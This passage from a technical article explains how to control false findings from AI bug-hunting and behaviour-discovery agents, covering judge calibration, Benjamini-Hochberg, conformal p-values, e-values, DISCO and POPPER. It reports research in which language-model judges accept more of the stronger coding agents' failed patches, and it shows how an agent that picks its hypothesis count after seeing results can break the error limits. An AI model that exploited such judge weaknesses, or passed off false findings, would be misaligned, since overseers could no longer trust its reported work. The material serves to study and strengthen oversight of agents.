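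The labels were also unreliable, which limits how accurate any correction fitted to them can make the scores. Before discussing their disagreements, the two reviewers had a kappa of 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Neither could be an expert on every package. Maaz and colleagues sent five particularly interesting reports to maintainers, who merged three patches but explained that another reported bug, Easter falling on a day other than Sunday, was intended behaviour for a different calendar.

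Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) later studied the same agent with newer models on ten programs, including databases and compilers, in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*. They filed 180 reports, 44 of which duplicated bugs that other people had also reported. Of the remaining 136, maintainers had confirmed 65, rejected three and not yet answered 68. They had therefore confirmed 96% of the reports they answered, but only 48% of the 136. Maintainers may well deal with the clearest cases first, so anyone calibrating a score on these outcomes would have to wait for the missing answers or get them some other way.

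### New agents, same judge

Even a well-calibrated filter can go wrong when the agents change. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) measured this with 35 publicly released versions of one coding agent, mostly built on different models. Each had tried to fix the same 250 software issues. Three language models, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Sol, read the issue and the proposed patch and judged whether the patch worked. Li checked their judgments against the projects' own tests. A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, went offline before finishing, so Li reports its results separately.

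The judges' false-alarm rates varied enormously with the agent.

| Judge | Median false-alarm rate | Range across the 35 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5–95% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5–90% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2–69% |

The better an agent was at fixing issues, the more often the judges accepted its failed patches. When failed patches for the same issue were compared, the judges' false-alarm rates were 21 to 26 points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half. The judges also accepted more of the stronger agents' correct patches, but this increase was smaller, so they were worse at telling those agents' good patches from bad ones. Li later found the same pattern in eight versions of a different coding agent, OpenHands, on the same issues. The pattern also fits Iyengar's finding that ordinary programming tests let through more of a strong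 model's wrong programs.

Next, Li tested whether a judge's old error rates could be reused instead of measuring new ones. For 20 pairs of successive versions, Li used the Rogan-Gladen formula to correct each judge's results on the new version with error rates measured on the old one. This made the comparison between versions worse in 59 of 60 cases and raised the average error from 3.8 percentage points to 19.5.

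In the running example, suppose new agents still produce 5% real findings, but their false candidates are more convincing and the false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 15%. The filter now passes 18.75% of the candidates. With the old error rates, the formula gives a base rate of (0.1875 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 10.9%. The team concludes that the new agents find twice as many real bugs, when the precision of its queue has fallen from 32% to 24%.

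The formula also divides any change in error rates by the gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. That gap is 0.80 in the example, but the median gap for Li's judges was only between 0.19 and 0.38, which magnifies the change about three to five times. Some of the increase in error was ordinary sampling noise, magnified in the same way. In simulations where the judges treated all agents alike, the old calibration still multiplied the error by about 1.5 to 1.7 on average, compared with 5.2 in the real data. For Claude Opus 5.5, on the patches it had judged, the error rose much less, from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

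These numbers may not apply directly to a bug-hunting pipeline, because the judges couldn't run any code and the tests that supplied the reference answers are sometimes wrong. A separate model, GPT-5.5, examined failed patches that most judges had accepted and disputed the tests' verdict on 23% of them. That rate was no higher for stronger agents, so wrong tests probably don't explain the pattern. No human had reviewed the patches.

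The cause of the drift is also unclear. Showing the judges the agent's closing message made no measurable difference to how many failed patches they accepted. In a second experiment, with customer-service agents, GPT-6 Sol rated GPT-4o well above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on shop tasks, although Claude's completion rate was nine percentage points higher. Li traced part of the problem to Claude often calling a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. The shop's policy forbids this, but the reference score doesn't penalize it. The judge cited that rule in almost a third of its wrongful rejections of Claude.

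Calibration sometimes transfers to new agents. Li cites work by Huang (2026) in which calibrating weak judges improved their probability estimates even for an agent left out of the calibration. But a correction can improve individual scores on average and still mislead a team about whether its new agents are better than the old ones.

### When to recalibrate

A calibration has no fixed lifetime because it can fail as soon as the agents, the filter, the code being searched or the reviewers' standards change. Many teams keep a frozen set of labelled candidates and rerun the filter on it, which helps them notice when a provider has changed the model behind the filter. A few changed verdicts are normal. When Li had the three judges reassess 100 old patches with the same prompt, they repeated their earlier verdicts only 86% to 91% of the time. Teams can't use the frozen set to detect that new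 agents write more convincing false reports, because it contains only old candidates.

Li recommends checking a random sample of current outputs at each release, with the old and new agents working on the same tasks. Forty tasks is a rough minimum for a trustworthy margin of error, and close comparisons need far more. The judges did little to reduce this checking. With 80 checked tasks, adding their verdicts through the tuned form of prediction-powered inference narrowed the margin of error by about 5%.

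A triage team also needs the fresh labels because the pass share doesn't show which kind of change has happened. A rise from 14% to 18.75% could mean that the base rate went from 5% to 10.9%, and multiplying the odds would then correct the scores. It could equally mean that the false-alarm rate went from 10% to 15%, and the same correction would then raise scores that are already too high. The team needs to check a little over 300 false candidates, or about 330 candidates in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase in the false-alarm rate. Only 16 or 17 of those candidates would be real, which is far too few to tell whether the hit rate has fallen from 90% to 80%.

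## How can a batch of findings be released with a limit on the share that are false?

A team can set a limit on the average share of false findings among those it releases, then calculate a cut-off for each batch from the candidates in it. The team needs a *p-value* for every new candidate, and usually a set of labelled false candidates that resemble the new ones, but it doesn't need the base rate or a calibrated score.

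A p-value is a number that is rarely small when a candidate is false. A false candidate has at most a 1% chance of a p-value of 0.01 or lower, at most a 5% chance of one of 0.05 or lower, and so on. A cut-off of 0.01 is strict for a single candidate, but it would let through about 95 of the 9,500 false candidates in the running example. If 300 real findings also pass, 24% of the released candidates are false. That share rises as real findings become rarer, so no fixed cut-off can keep it steady from batch to batch.

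The traditional remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk of releasing even one false finding by the number of tests. To keep that risk to at most 10% among 10,000 candidates, the team would release only those with a p-value of 0.00001 or less, which few filters can produce.

### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

Benjamini and Hochberg gave a procedure for limiting the false discovery rate to a chosen level q. It sorts the m candidates from the smallest p-value to the largest and gives the candidate in position i a limit of i × q / m. It then releases the last candidate whose p-value is within its limit, along with all those before it.

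Here is the procedure at level 0.1 for ten candidates.

| Position | p-value | Limit | Within its limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.02 | yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.03 | yes |
| 4 | 0.028 | 0.04 | yes |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.05 | yes |
| 6 | 0.09 | 0.06 | no |
| 7 | 0.2 | 0.07 | no |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.08 | no |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0.09 | no |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.10 | no |

The procedure releases five candidates. An uncorrected cut-off at 0.1 would release six, and Bonferroni, with a limit of 0.01 for every candidate, would release two. A candidate can be released even if its p-value exceeds its own limit. For example, if the fourth p-value were 0.042, the team would still release that candidate because the fifth p-value is within its limit.

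With a cut-off of t, at most about m × t false candidates pass on average. If R candidates pass in total, the false share is roughly m × t / R at worst. Benjamini and Hochberg showed that their procedure picks the cut-off that releases the most candidates while keeping this estimate at or below q. In the example, a cut-off of 0.045 gives an estimate of 10 × 0.045 / 5, or 9%. Raising the cut-off to 0.09 to include the sixth candidate raises the estimate to 15%.

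They illustrated the gain with a trial that compared two heart attack treatments on 15 outcomes. At a level of 0.05, the Bonferroni correction supports three of the differences. The new procedure also supports a fourth, lower mortality, whose p-value of 0.0095 is below its limit of 0.013.

### What the guarantee covers

The procedure limits the average false share over many batches, not the share in any one batch. The average is at most the chosen level, q, times the share of candidates that are false. If 95% of the candidates in each batch are false and q is 0.1, the limit is 9.5%. Ten releases with no false findings and an eleventh with only false findings would meet that limit. With the same q, if a batch has no real findings, the procedure releases nothing at least 90% of the time, but anything it does release is false.

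That last case matters for teams that handle many small batches. Suppose agents search 100 programs, only five of which have real flaws, and the team runs the procedure separately on each program. Nine or ten of the other 95 programs may produce a false release. If each of the five flawed programs yields one real finding, about two thirds of everything released is false, although each program met its limit. Benjamini and Yekutieli note in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* (2001) that controlling each group separately also controls the combined results only when the groups are large and don't consist entirely of false candidates. Pooling the programs into one batch avoids the problem.

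The original proof also assumes that the false candidates' p-values are independent. Agents that share a model or look at the same code can easily violate this assumption. Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that the procedure still works under a form of positive dependence. Roughly, a higher p-value for one false candidate must never make high p-values for the others less likely. Shared mistakes may well produce this pattern, but a team would have trouble proving it. Even if the guarantee holds, dependence can make the share of false findings vary more from batch to batch, because similar false reports tend to pass or fail together.

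For any other kind of dependence, they showed that dividing q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m is enough. With ten candidates the divisor is 2.93, so a level of 0.1 becomes 0.034 and the procedure releases two of the ten above instead of five. With 10,000 candidates the divisor is 9.8, and the level falls to about 0.01.

The procedure also assumes the list of candidates is fixed in advance. If agents choose what to test next based on earlier results, the team needs other tools, such as e-values.

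### Turning a filter's score into a p-value

A filter produces scores, and a score of 0.99 isn't a p-value of 0.01. But a team can convert any score by ranking the new candidate among n labelled false candidates that it didn't use to train or tune the filter:

p-value = (1 + number of labelled false candidates that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

If 11 of 999 labelled false candidates score at least as high as a new candidate, its p-value is 12 / 1,000, or 0.012. If the new candidate is also false and comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so its chance of landing in the top 12 is 1.2%.

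Statisticians call this a *conformal p-value*. Only the order of the scores matters, so a badly calibrated filter works as well as a calibrated one with the same ranking. A filter that ranks poorly gives few small p-values, so the team releases few findings, but the limit on the share that are false still holds.

All the new candidates share one set of labelled cases, so their p-values are not independent. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, studied this dependence in systems that detect unusual cases, such as fraudulent transactions, by comparing them with normal ones. They proved that the dependence is positive, so the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure remains valid. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the same result in textbook form.

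Other methods are less robust. Fisher's combination test combines all the p-values to test whether a batch contains anything real. Bates and colleagues showed that with three times as many new cases as labelled ones, it gives a false positive for 20.5% of batches that contain nothing real, instead of the intended 5%.

Releasing every candidate that a conformal method labels "real" with 90% confidence, without the procedure, can produce a batch that is mostly false. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, tried this on a set of molecules of which 3% were active against an HIV target. About 80% of the molecules selected at 90% confidence were inactive, as were more than 35% of those selected at 99%. The confidence levels were correct on average over all the molecules, but the errors were concentrated among the few selected. This is the base-rate problem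 again, and raising the confidence reduces it but does not eliminate it.

Jin and Candès's own method, conformal selection, feeds p-values into the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, and on the same data it kept the false share almost exactly at the chosen level. In the version they recommend for yes-or-no outcomes, the p-value is the number of labelled false candidates that score higher than the new candidate, plus one, divided by the number of all labelled candidates, real and false, plus one. If 500 of 1,000 labelled candidates are false and four of those score higher than the new candidate, the p-value is 5 / 1,001, or about 0.005. Ranking the new candidate among the 500 false ones alone would give 5 / 501, or about 0.01.

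Smaller p-values mean more releases, but the method now depends on the base rate staying the same. If half of the labelled candidates were real but only 5% of the new batch are, a nominal limit of 10% allows an average false share of about 19%. Ranking among false candidates alone avoids this risk. When the base rate stays at 5%, the two versions give almost the same p-values, so a triage team whose real findings are rare has little reason to take the risk.

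### How many labelled false candidates a team needs

With n labelled false candidates, the smallest possible p-value is 1 / (n + 1). Releasing 400 of 10,000 candidates at level 0.1 requires the 400th smallest p-value to be at most 400 × 0.1 / 10,000, or 0.004, so the team needs at least 249 labelled false candidates. With exactly 249, a candidate gets a p-value of 0.004 only if it outscores all of them. If only 399 candidates do so, the procedure can't release them, although it could release 400.

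The filter in the running example isn't good enough to release 400 findings at that level. Under the earlier assumption of two equal bell curves, it would produce roughly the following results from the batch of 10,000.

| Limit on the false share | Released | Real | False | Hit rate | Labelled false candidates needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 138 | 131 | 7 | 26% | 1,450 |
| 10% | 212 | 192 | 20 | 38% | 470 |
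| 20% | 330 | 267 | 63 | 53% | 150 |

A stricter limit takes more labels because it releases fewer candidates, and each must stand out from a larger set of labelled false ones. If the team wanted the 10% limit to hold under every kind of dependence, it would release only about 45 candidates and need more than 20,000 labelled false ones.

These are bare minimums, and a team that uses them depends heavily on luck. The guarantee holds on average over all the labelled sets the team might have drawn, but the team has only one. With 249 labelled cases, a cut-off of 0.004 corresponds to the highest score among them. If that score is unusually low, the cut-off is too lenient. There is a 13% chance that the true false-alarm rate is more than twice the intended 0.4%, and a 5% chance that it is more than three times as high. Reusing the same set repeats the error in every batch. With 2,499 labelled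 cases, the chance of more than double the intended rate falls to about 0.5%.

Bates and colleagues offer a correction that raises the p-values enough to make them valid for, say, 90% of the labelled sets a team could draw. With 1,000 labelled false candidates, the smallest p-value rises from 0.001 to 0.0046. To reach 0.004, a team needs about 1,150 labelled false candidates with the correction, compared with 249 without it.

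### When the labelled cases stop matching the new ones

The ranking argument requires *exchangeability*, which means that if the new candidate is false, shuffling it with the labelled false ones must not change the probabilities of their scores. A random sample from the batch satisfies this. Jin and Candès have a version of their proof for this case, in which chemists test a random sample from a library of molecules and use the results to select from the rest, and a triage team can do the same. At a 5% base rate, checking about 500 random candidates yields the roughly 470 false ones that a 10% limit requires, plus about 25 real findings.

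Labels from everyday review are a poor substitute because they cover only the false candidates that passed the filter. Those candidates have high scores, which makes the new p-values too large. The limit should still hold, but the team loses real findings. Old false reports that were easy to reject make the p-values too small, which breaks the limit.

New agents can break it too, since a filter's false-alarm rate can depend heavily on the agent, as Li found. Suppose a team keeps its old labelled set and new agents triple the number of false candidates above the cut-off in the 10% row of the table. The release then contains 192 real findings and 60 false ones, a false share of 24%. The 40 extra passes also raise the procedure's estimate of the number of real findings, so it loosens the cut-off and makes the problem worse. A new target can cause the same problem if its code makes wrong reports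 look more plausible.

Duplicates cause two problems. First, if the team merges them in the labelled set but not in the new batch, mistakes that many agents make are more common among the new candidates than among the labelled ones. Second, if 100 reports of the same real flaw pass, a 10% limit allows 11 false reports, so merging the duplicates afterwards leaves one real finding and up to 11 false ones. Teams should merge duplicates in the same way in both sets before calculating any p-values.

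### Two tests from 2026

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, tested a related method on models that judge answers to factual questions. Two models answered 2,000 questions from each of four datasets, and four small judge models decided whether each answer was right, which made 32 combinations of answering model, dataset and judge. Each judge first assessed the answer without search results. If its uncertainty was too high, it tried again with three web search results, and if its uncertainty was still too high, it gave no verdict.

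The researchers used half of the questions in each dataset to set the two uncertainty cut-offs. For each pair of cut-offs, they calculated an upper confidence bound on the share of wrong verdicts. Among the pairs with a bound below the target, they chose the one that kept the most verdicts. They measured errors on the other half and repeated this for 100 random splits. The method aims to keep the error rate below the target for 95% of the calibration samples a team might draw, which is a stronger guarantee than keeping it below the target on average.

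The average error was at or below the target in all 32 combinations, for targets from 5% to 25%. But at the 5% target, no combination kept more than 21% of its verdicts, and most kept almost none. Searching the web greatly increased the share kept at looser targets. In one case with a 20% target, the share rose from 7% to 82%.

The result is encouraging, but the guarantee is less secure than it looks because the confidence bound holds for a pair of cut-offs fixed in advance, while the method searches many pairs and picks the best. Badshah and colleagues also tried a correction for this search. At a 10% target, it cut the share of verdicts kept from 63% to 1% on one dataset and from 87% to zero on another. They consider the correction far too cautious, since neighbouring cut-offs select nearly the same verdicts, and the measured errors support this view. But those errors are averages over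 the splits. Where the average is 9% against a target of 10%, with a typical spread of one or two points, some splits probably exceeded the target.

The researchers repeated the searches about three months later, when many of the web pages had changed, and the old cut-offs still kept average errors below the target. But they say the cut-offs must be recalibrated for a new task, a new judge or a new model to be judged.

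A triage team would also have to apply the method's error bound only to candidates that the filter passes, because the method counts wrong rejections as well as wrong approvals. In the running example, a filter that confidently rejects every candidate is wrong only 5% of the time, so it would meet a 10% target without finding anything.

The other test concerns p-values based on very few comparison cases. Perets and Mannor (2026), in *Finite Resources False Discovery Rate Control in Structured Hypothesis Spaces*, simulated 400 settings based on ten datasets, with 1,000 points from each and a target of 10%. When they estimated each p-value from a small sample and treated it as exact, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure went well over the target. Two new rules that account for the uncertainty in these estimates stayed below the target on average.

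A careless p-value estimate can release many false candidates. A false candidate has a one in seven chance of outscoring six other false ones. If the team divides the number that beat it, zero, by six, the p-value is zero and the procedure releases the candidate at any level. That would happen to about 1,360 of the 9,500 false candidates in the running example. Adding one to both numbers, as in the conformal formula, gives a p-value of 1/7 instead of zero.

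But Perets and Mannor describe the usual estimate as the one with the added ones, and that estimate should be safe in a simulation like theirs. They attribute the excess errors to both estimation error and a misspecified model, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. They also say their labels come from running another statistical procedure on the exact p-values, so some of the "false" discoveries may be disagreements between procedures. The simulation is therefore weak evidence that small samples alone break the guarantee.

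Their second experiment shows more clearly how a small sample can prevent any findings from being released. A model judge compared the answers of 12 models with a fixed baseline on 805 prompts, and the task was to find prompts on which most of the models beat the baseline. Six models supplied the evidence and the other six supplied the ground truth. With six comparisons, the smallest valid p-value is 1/7, or 0.14, so at a 10% limit the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can't release anything, however good the evidence.

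| Method | Prompts released | False share | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamini-Hochberg, valid p-values | 0 | – | 0% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, without the added ones | 48 | 2.1% | 9% |
| The two new rules | 167 and 168 | 4.2% | 31–32% |

The invalid p-values did no harm here, but nothing guaranteed that. The new rules found more by assuming a particular shape for the distribution of p-values among real cases and fitting it to all 805 prompts at once. That assumption takes the place of the missing comparison cases. It worked in this single run, where the ground truth came from the same judge.

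A triage team has the same problem if it calibrates separately for each type of flaw or each programming language. With six labelled false candidates per type, it can't release any findings at a 10% limit. The team has to label more candidates, pool similar types, or accept an assumption like the one Perets and Mannor make.

### What the limit leaves out

A limit on false findings places no limit on misses. At the 10% limit, the example filter releases 192 real findings and discards 308.

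Jin and Candès point out that a team can reverse the labels and limit the share of real cases among the discards. They suggest this for hiring, where an employer may want to avoid screening out qualified applicants, and for medicine, where a model might set aside low-risk patients. When real findings are rare, the limit has to be very low to be useful. In the running example, only 5% of the discards would be real even if the filter discarded everything. With a limit of 1%, the filter would pass about 875 candidates and still miss about 90 real findings, or 18% of all the real ones.

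The false discovery rate also gives every error the same weight. Jin and Candès consider this reasonable when each selected candidate takes about as much effort to follow up, but the effort varies much more for security reports. A false report of a minor bug may waste ten minutes, while a false report of a critical one can set off an emergency repair. A release with 90 real but trivial bugs and ten false reports of critical flaws has a false share of only 10%, even though every report in it that looked urgent was wrong.

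One remedy is to run the procedure separately on the critical reports, with labelled false candidates of the same kind. Another is to count a candidate as real only if its confirmed severity reaches a chosen threshold, which is possible because conformal selection can handle outcomes measured on a scale. Requiring a certain severity can make a large difference, since experts confirmed many more of Anthropic's serious candidates as flaws than as flaws of the severity the model had assigned.

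## What changes when agents choose their next hypothesis from earlier results?

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure assumes the list of candidates stays the same while the results come in, but agents seldom work that way. Suppose an agent wants to find dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. It tries a few prompts for each of twenty dishes, picks the dish with the largest difference, collects more recipes for it, and stops as soon as the difference is statistically significant. The agent has used its results to choose what to test and when to stop, and either choice can make an ordinary p-value too small.

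If language makes no difference for any dish, twenty independent tests still have a 64% chance of producing at least one p-value of 0.05 or lower. The agent can avoid this problem by testing its chosen dish only on recipes it did not use to make the choice.

New recipes don't solve the stopping problem, because every extra look at the data is another opportunity for a false positive. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys in which people picked between imaginary political candidates at random, so no feature of a candidate had any effect. A researcher who calculated a p-value after every ten respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th, and stopped at the first one below 0.05 would have reported an effect in about 35% of the surveys. With unlimited data, the figure can reach 100%, according to *Always Valid Inference* (2015).

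### Betting against "this candidate is false"

An *e-value* is a non-negative measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when a candidate is false. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) explains it as the money a gambler holds after starting with $1 and betting against the claim that the candidate is false. The bets must be fair or unfavourable if that claim is true, so a large gain is evidence against the claim.

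For example, an agent suspects that more than 20% of a model's summaries run to over 100 words. Each long summary doubles the gambler's money, and each short one takes away a quarter of it. If exactly 20% are long, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1, so the gambler gains nothing on average. After 40 summaries, the gambler's initial $1 has become about $66 if 16 were long, or about three cents if eight were.

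The gambler can look at the money after every bet and stop at any time. When the candidate is false, the chance that $1 ever grows to $20 is at most 5%. In general, the chance of ever reaching $1/α is at most α, a result called Ville's inequality. In the survey simulation, a test based on this result kept false reports below 5% despite 241 looks at the data.

The agent can also change its bets as it learns, provided it sets each bet before seeing the output that decides it. The running product of the payoffs from these bets is an *e-process*, which remains a valid e-value whenever the agent stops. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) recommends betting for unplanned searches because multiplying the money is convincing even without a complete strategy laid out in advance.

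Each bet needs new evidence, though. Ten readings of the same bug report don't count as ten fair bets, because a report that misled the filter once will probably mislead it again. The final e-value must also be the amount held at the end, not the highest amount reached along the way, which can average more than $1 even for a false candidate.

A low e-value doesn't show that a candidate is false. A gambler who starts with $1 and never bets ends with $1 whether or not the candidate is true, so a low e-value may only mean that the agent chose poor bets.

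Most statistical software produces p-values, which an agent can convert with the formula

e-value = κ × p^(κ − 1)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the team chooses in advance. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5, and a p-value of 1 becomes 0.5. The conversion loses a lot of evidence. A single test needs a p-value of about 0.0006 to reach 20, but two successive tests with p-values of 0.01 reach 25.

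### Releasing several findings with e-BH

Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, adapted the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to e-values and called the result e-BH. For K candidates and a false discovery rate limit of α, it sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest k for which

k-th largest e-value ≥ K / (α × k)

It then keeps the k candidates with the largest e-values. The table shows this procedure at level 0.1 for five candidates, first with K = 5 and then with K fixed beforehand at 10.

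| Position | e-value | Needed if K = 5 | Needed if K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 12 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| 4 | 2 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 10 | 20 |

With the same evidence, the procedure keeps two candidates when K = 5 and none when K = 10. A team that allows for ten hypotheses but tests only five can therefore lose candidates it would have kept with K = 5.

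A short proof shows that e-BH limits the false discovery rate. If the procedure keeps R candidates, each false one adds 1/R to the false share. Each kept candidate has an e-value of at least K / (αR), so 1/R is at most α/K times its e-value. The e-value of a false candidate averages at most 1, and there are at most K false candidates, so the average false share is at most α.

This argument only adds averages, so it holds however strongly the e-values depend on one another. Agents can therefore test overlapping hypotheses or use the same data without exceeding the limit, as long as each e-value is valid by itself. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), the limit also holds when agents use earlier results to choose the next hypothesis and to decide when to stop testing.

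But the proof treats K as a fixed number, and an agent that chooses K from its results can break the limit. Suppose every hypothesis is false and an agent tests up to ten of them, placing a fair $1 bet on each. The first bet has a 10% chance of paying $10 and otherwise pays nothing. The second has a 5% chance of paying $20, the third a 3.3% chance of paying $30, and so on. The agent stops at its first win and runs e-BH with K set to the number of hypotheses tested so far, which is always just small enough for the winning hypothesis to pass. It releases a false finding 26% of the time, against a limit of 10%. With K fixed at 10, a single finding would need an e-value of 100, and the limit would hold.

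Even with the right K, e-BH tends to be too conservative. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) reports that e-BH's false discovery rate is often much lower than the target, so the procedure discards real findings it could have kept.

### How DISCO counts hypotheses after the fact

In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to use the number of hypotheses an agent actually tested. Their method, DISCO, comes from Google DeepMind and searches for patterns in a model's behaviour rather than individual examples. For instance, it found that an image model draws more orange cats when the prompt describes a gentle cat than an aggressive one.

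The paper defines a behaviour discovery algorithm as one that receives a target model, a budget of queries and a family of hypotheses. Each hypothesis has a null version, which states that the model lacks the behaviour. The algorithm queries the model until it uses up the budget or stops early, then returns the null versions it rejects. A false discovery is a rejected null version that was true.

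In each round of DISCO, a language model called the selector returns to an earlier hypothesis or proposes a new one. Before a new hypothesis gets any queries, an agent commits to a statistical test and a baseline for every round that tests it. A separate model call writes the prompts without access to any results. The target model answers them, the test gives a p-value, and DISCO converts this to an e-value and multiplies it into the hypothesis's running product. When the budget runs out, DISCO runs e-BH with K equal to the number of hypotheses it tested.

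Two restrictions prevent the cheating in the ten-bet example. DISCO freezes a hypothesis once its total reaches a ceiling or it has had the maximum number of rounds. It also hides the target's outputs and the exact totals from the selector, which learns only which broad range, or bin, each total falls in. In the main experiments, the ceiling was 50, the maximum was three rounds, and the bins were below 0.99, from 0.99 to 50, and 50 or more. The selector had to abandon any hypothesis in the lowest bin.

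The selector's decisions, and therefore K, can now depend on a hypothesis's results only through its bins. For a false hypothesis with a given history of bins, K carries no further information about the exact total. Madras and colleagues can therefore simulate how large that total is on average and put the answer into the proof. With two bins, below the ceiling and above it, the limit is

FDR ≤ α × E + M × P

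Here α is the level at which DISCO runs e-BH, and M is the largest number of hypotheses the budget allows. P is the chance that a false hypothesis reaches the ceiling within its allowed rounds. E is the average total of a false hypothesis that stays below the ceiling, at the number of rounds that makes this average largest.

The first part of the sum covers runs in which every false hypothesis stays below the ceiling. The second part covers runs in which at least one false hypothesis reaches the ceiling, and it pessimistically counts everything released in those runs as false.

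In one of their examples, α is 0.05, M is 30, the ceiling is 50 and κ is 0.2. Simulation gives an E of 0.75 and a P of 0.26%, so the limit is 0.0375 + 0.078, or about 12%. Raising the ceiling to 200 and κ to 0.5 makes P tiny and lowers the limit to about 5.2%. A team can work backwards from the overall limit it wants to the stricter α it needs. With the first settings, no α can meet a 5% limit under this simple formula, because the second term alone is 7.8%. A tighter calculation, which accounts for the total query budget, allows an α of 0.026.

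The experiments used a second version of the limit, which DISCO can calculate after a run from the number of hypotheses tested and the rounds each received. This version limits the average false share to 10% if no false hypothesis reached the ceiling. On average, a false hypothesis should reach the ceiling in about 3% of runs. Counting the false share in those runs as 100% gives an overall limit of about 13%.

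The method also requires the p-values of false hypotheses to follow a known distribution, which a small random adjustment can ensure, and each output to depend only on its own prompt. The second condition holds for a fixed model that starts every conversation afresh, but may fail if the model remembers earlier queries or its provider updates it partway through.

### What DISCO found in five tasks

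Madras and colleagues tested the method on two text tasks and three image tasks. The agents looked for dishes whose recipes are longer in one language, topics on which a model doesn't hedge, prompts that favour certain cat colours, activities that a model draws as right-handed, and patterns that a model can or can't complete symmetrically. Each search had 400 to 900 queries.

Madras and colleagues first ran five kinds of agent that use no statistical test. These ranged from one that only asks the target model to describe its own behaviour to an "investigator" that keeps a log and uses it to plan each batch of queries. The agents' false discovery rates were about 40% to 95%. Results for single tasks varied even more. On the recipe task, a red-teaming agent had a rate of 83% when it ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 8% when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the symmetry task, one image model predicted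 that it would often fail on dense or complicated patterns, but then completed 99 of 100 correctly.

Next, they gave each agent half of the budget to propose findings and used the other half to test them on new queries, with e-BH at a limit of 10%. The average rate fell to 2% or less on the text tasks and to between 7% and 19% on the image tasks. The agents also lost 36% of their true discoveries on average. DISCO did much better, as these averages per search show.

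| Method | True findings, text | FDR, text | True findings, images | FDR, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator, no test | 4.0 | 27% | 3.5 | 53% |
| Investigator with e-BH | 3.0 | 2% | 2.4 | 10% |
| Search in rounds, K fixed in advance | 4.4 | 1% | 4.1 | 0% |
| DISCO | 7.1 | 0% | 6.9 | 1% |
| Search in rounds, release at an e-value of 10 | 7.9 | 1% | 5.9 | 1% |

The fairest comparison for DISCO is the search that fixed K in advance, because the two work in nearly the same way. DISCO made over 60% more true discoveries than that search, but had almost no advantage on the symmetry task, with 1.05 true findings against 1.00. Its gain over the investigator is harder to interpret, because the untested agents reported an average of 7.5 findings in almost every task, which suggests a preset cap.

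Hiding the outputs from the selector did no visible harm. The DISCO figures combine runs with three bins and runs that let the selector see exact totals and outputs but had a looser guarantee. The three-bin runs made more true discoveries on the text tasks (8.9 against 5.3) and about the same number on the image tasks.

The last row shows that these tasks were a mild test of error control. That method releases every hypothesis whose e-value reaches 10, without correcting for the number tested, yet almost none of its findings were false, probably because many of the hypotheses were true. In a separate simulation where real patterns were rare, the same rule exceeded its error limit, while DISCO stayed within it. A triage team with a 5% base rate is in a situation closer to that simulation.

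Nobody has a complete list of a model's behaviours, so Madras and colleagues judged whether each finding was true by replication. They sent 100 new queries and repeated the statistical test. Their main estimate of the false share doubles the number of p-values above 0.5, because false findings give such values half of the time. Counting a finding as false whenever the repeated test did not give a p-value below 0.05 produced slightly higher rates for DISCO, 3% on text and 2% on images.

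The replication used the same discovery agent and target model, so an agent that misjudges which answers contain hedging, for instance, can "confirm" a false pattern by repeating the error. A finding may also hold only for prompts written in one particular way, a question Madras and colleagues leave to later work. Some agents proposed hypotheses that no query could properly test, which may explain why e-BH sometimes exceeded its target.

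### Testing one hypothesis in several ways

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces POPPER, which tests a single hypothesis. A design agent proposes something that should be true if the hypothesis is wrong, and a second agent tests that prediction and returns a p-value. POPPER converts the p-values to e-values and multiplies them. It accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches 1/α, and otherwise stops after a set number of tests. The design agent sees earlier p-values but only the column names and descriptions of data it hasn't used, so it can't choose tests based on whether those data look favourable.

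One example is the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, an immune signal. At an α of 0.1, the product has to reach 10.

| Round | Test | p-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do the gene's proteins bind to parts of the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Does the gene's activity rise and fall with that of pathway genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 2.67 |
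| 3 | Do variants that affect the gene's activity also affect the pathway? | no result | – |
| 4 | Do rare variants of the gene go with immune traits? | 0.00047 | 30.78 |

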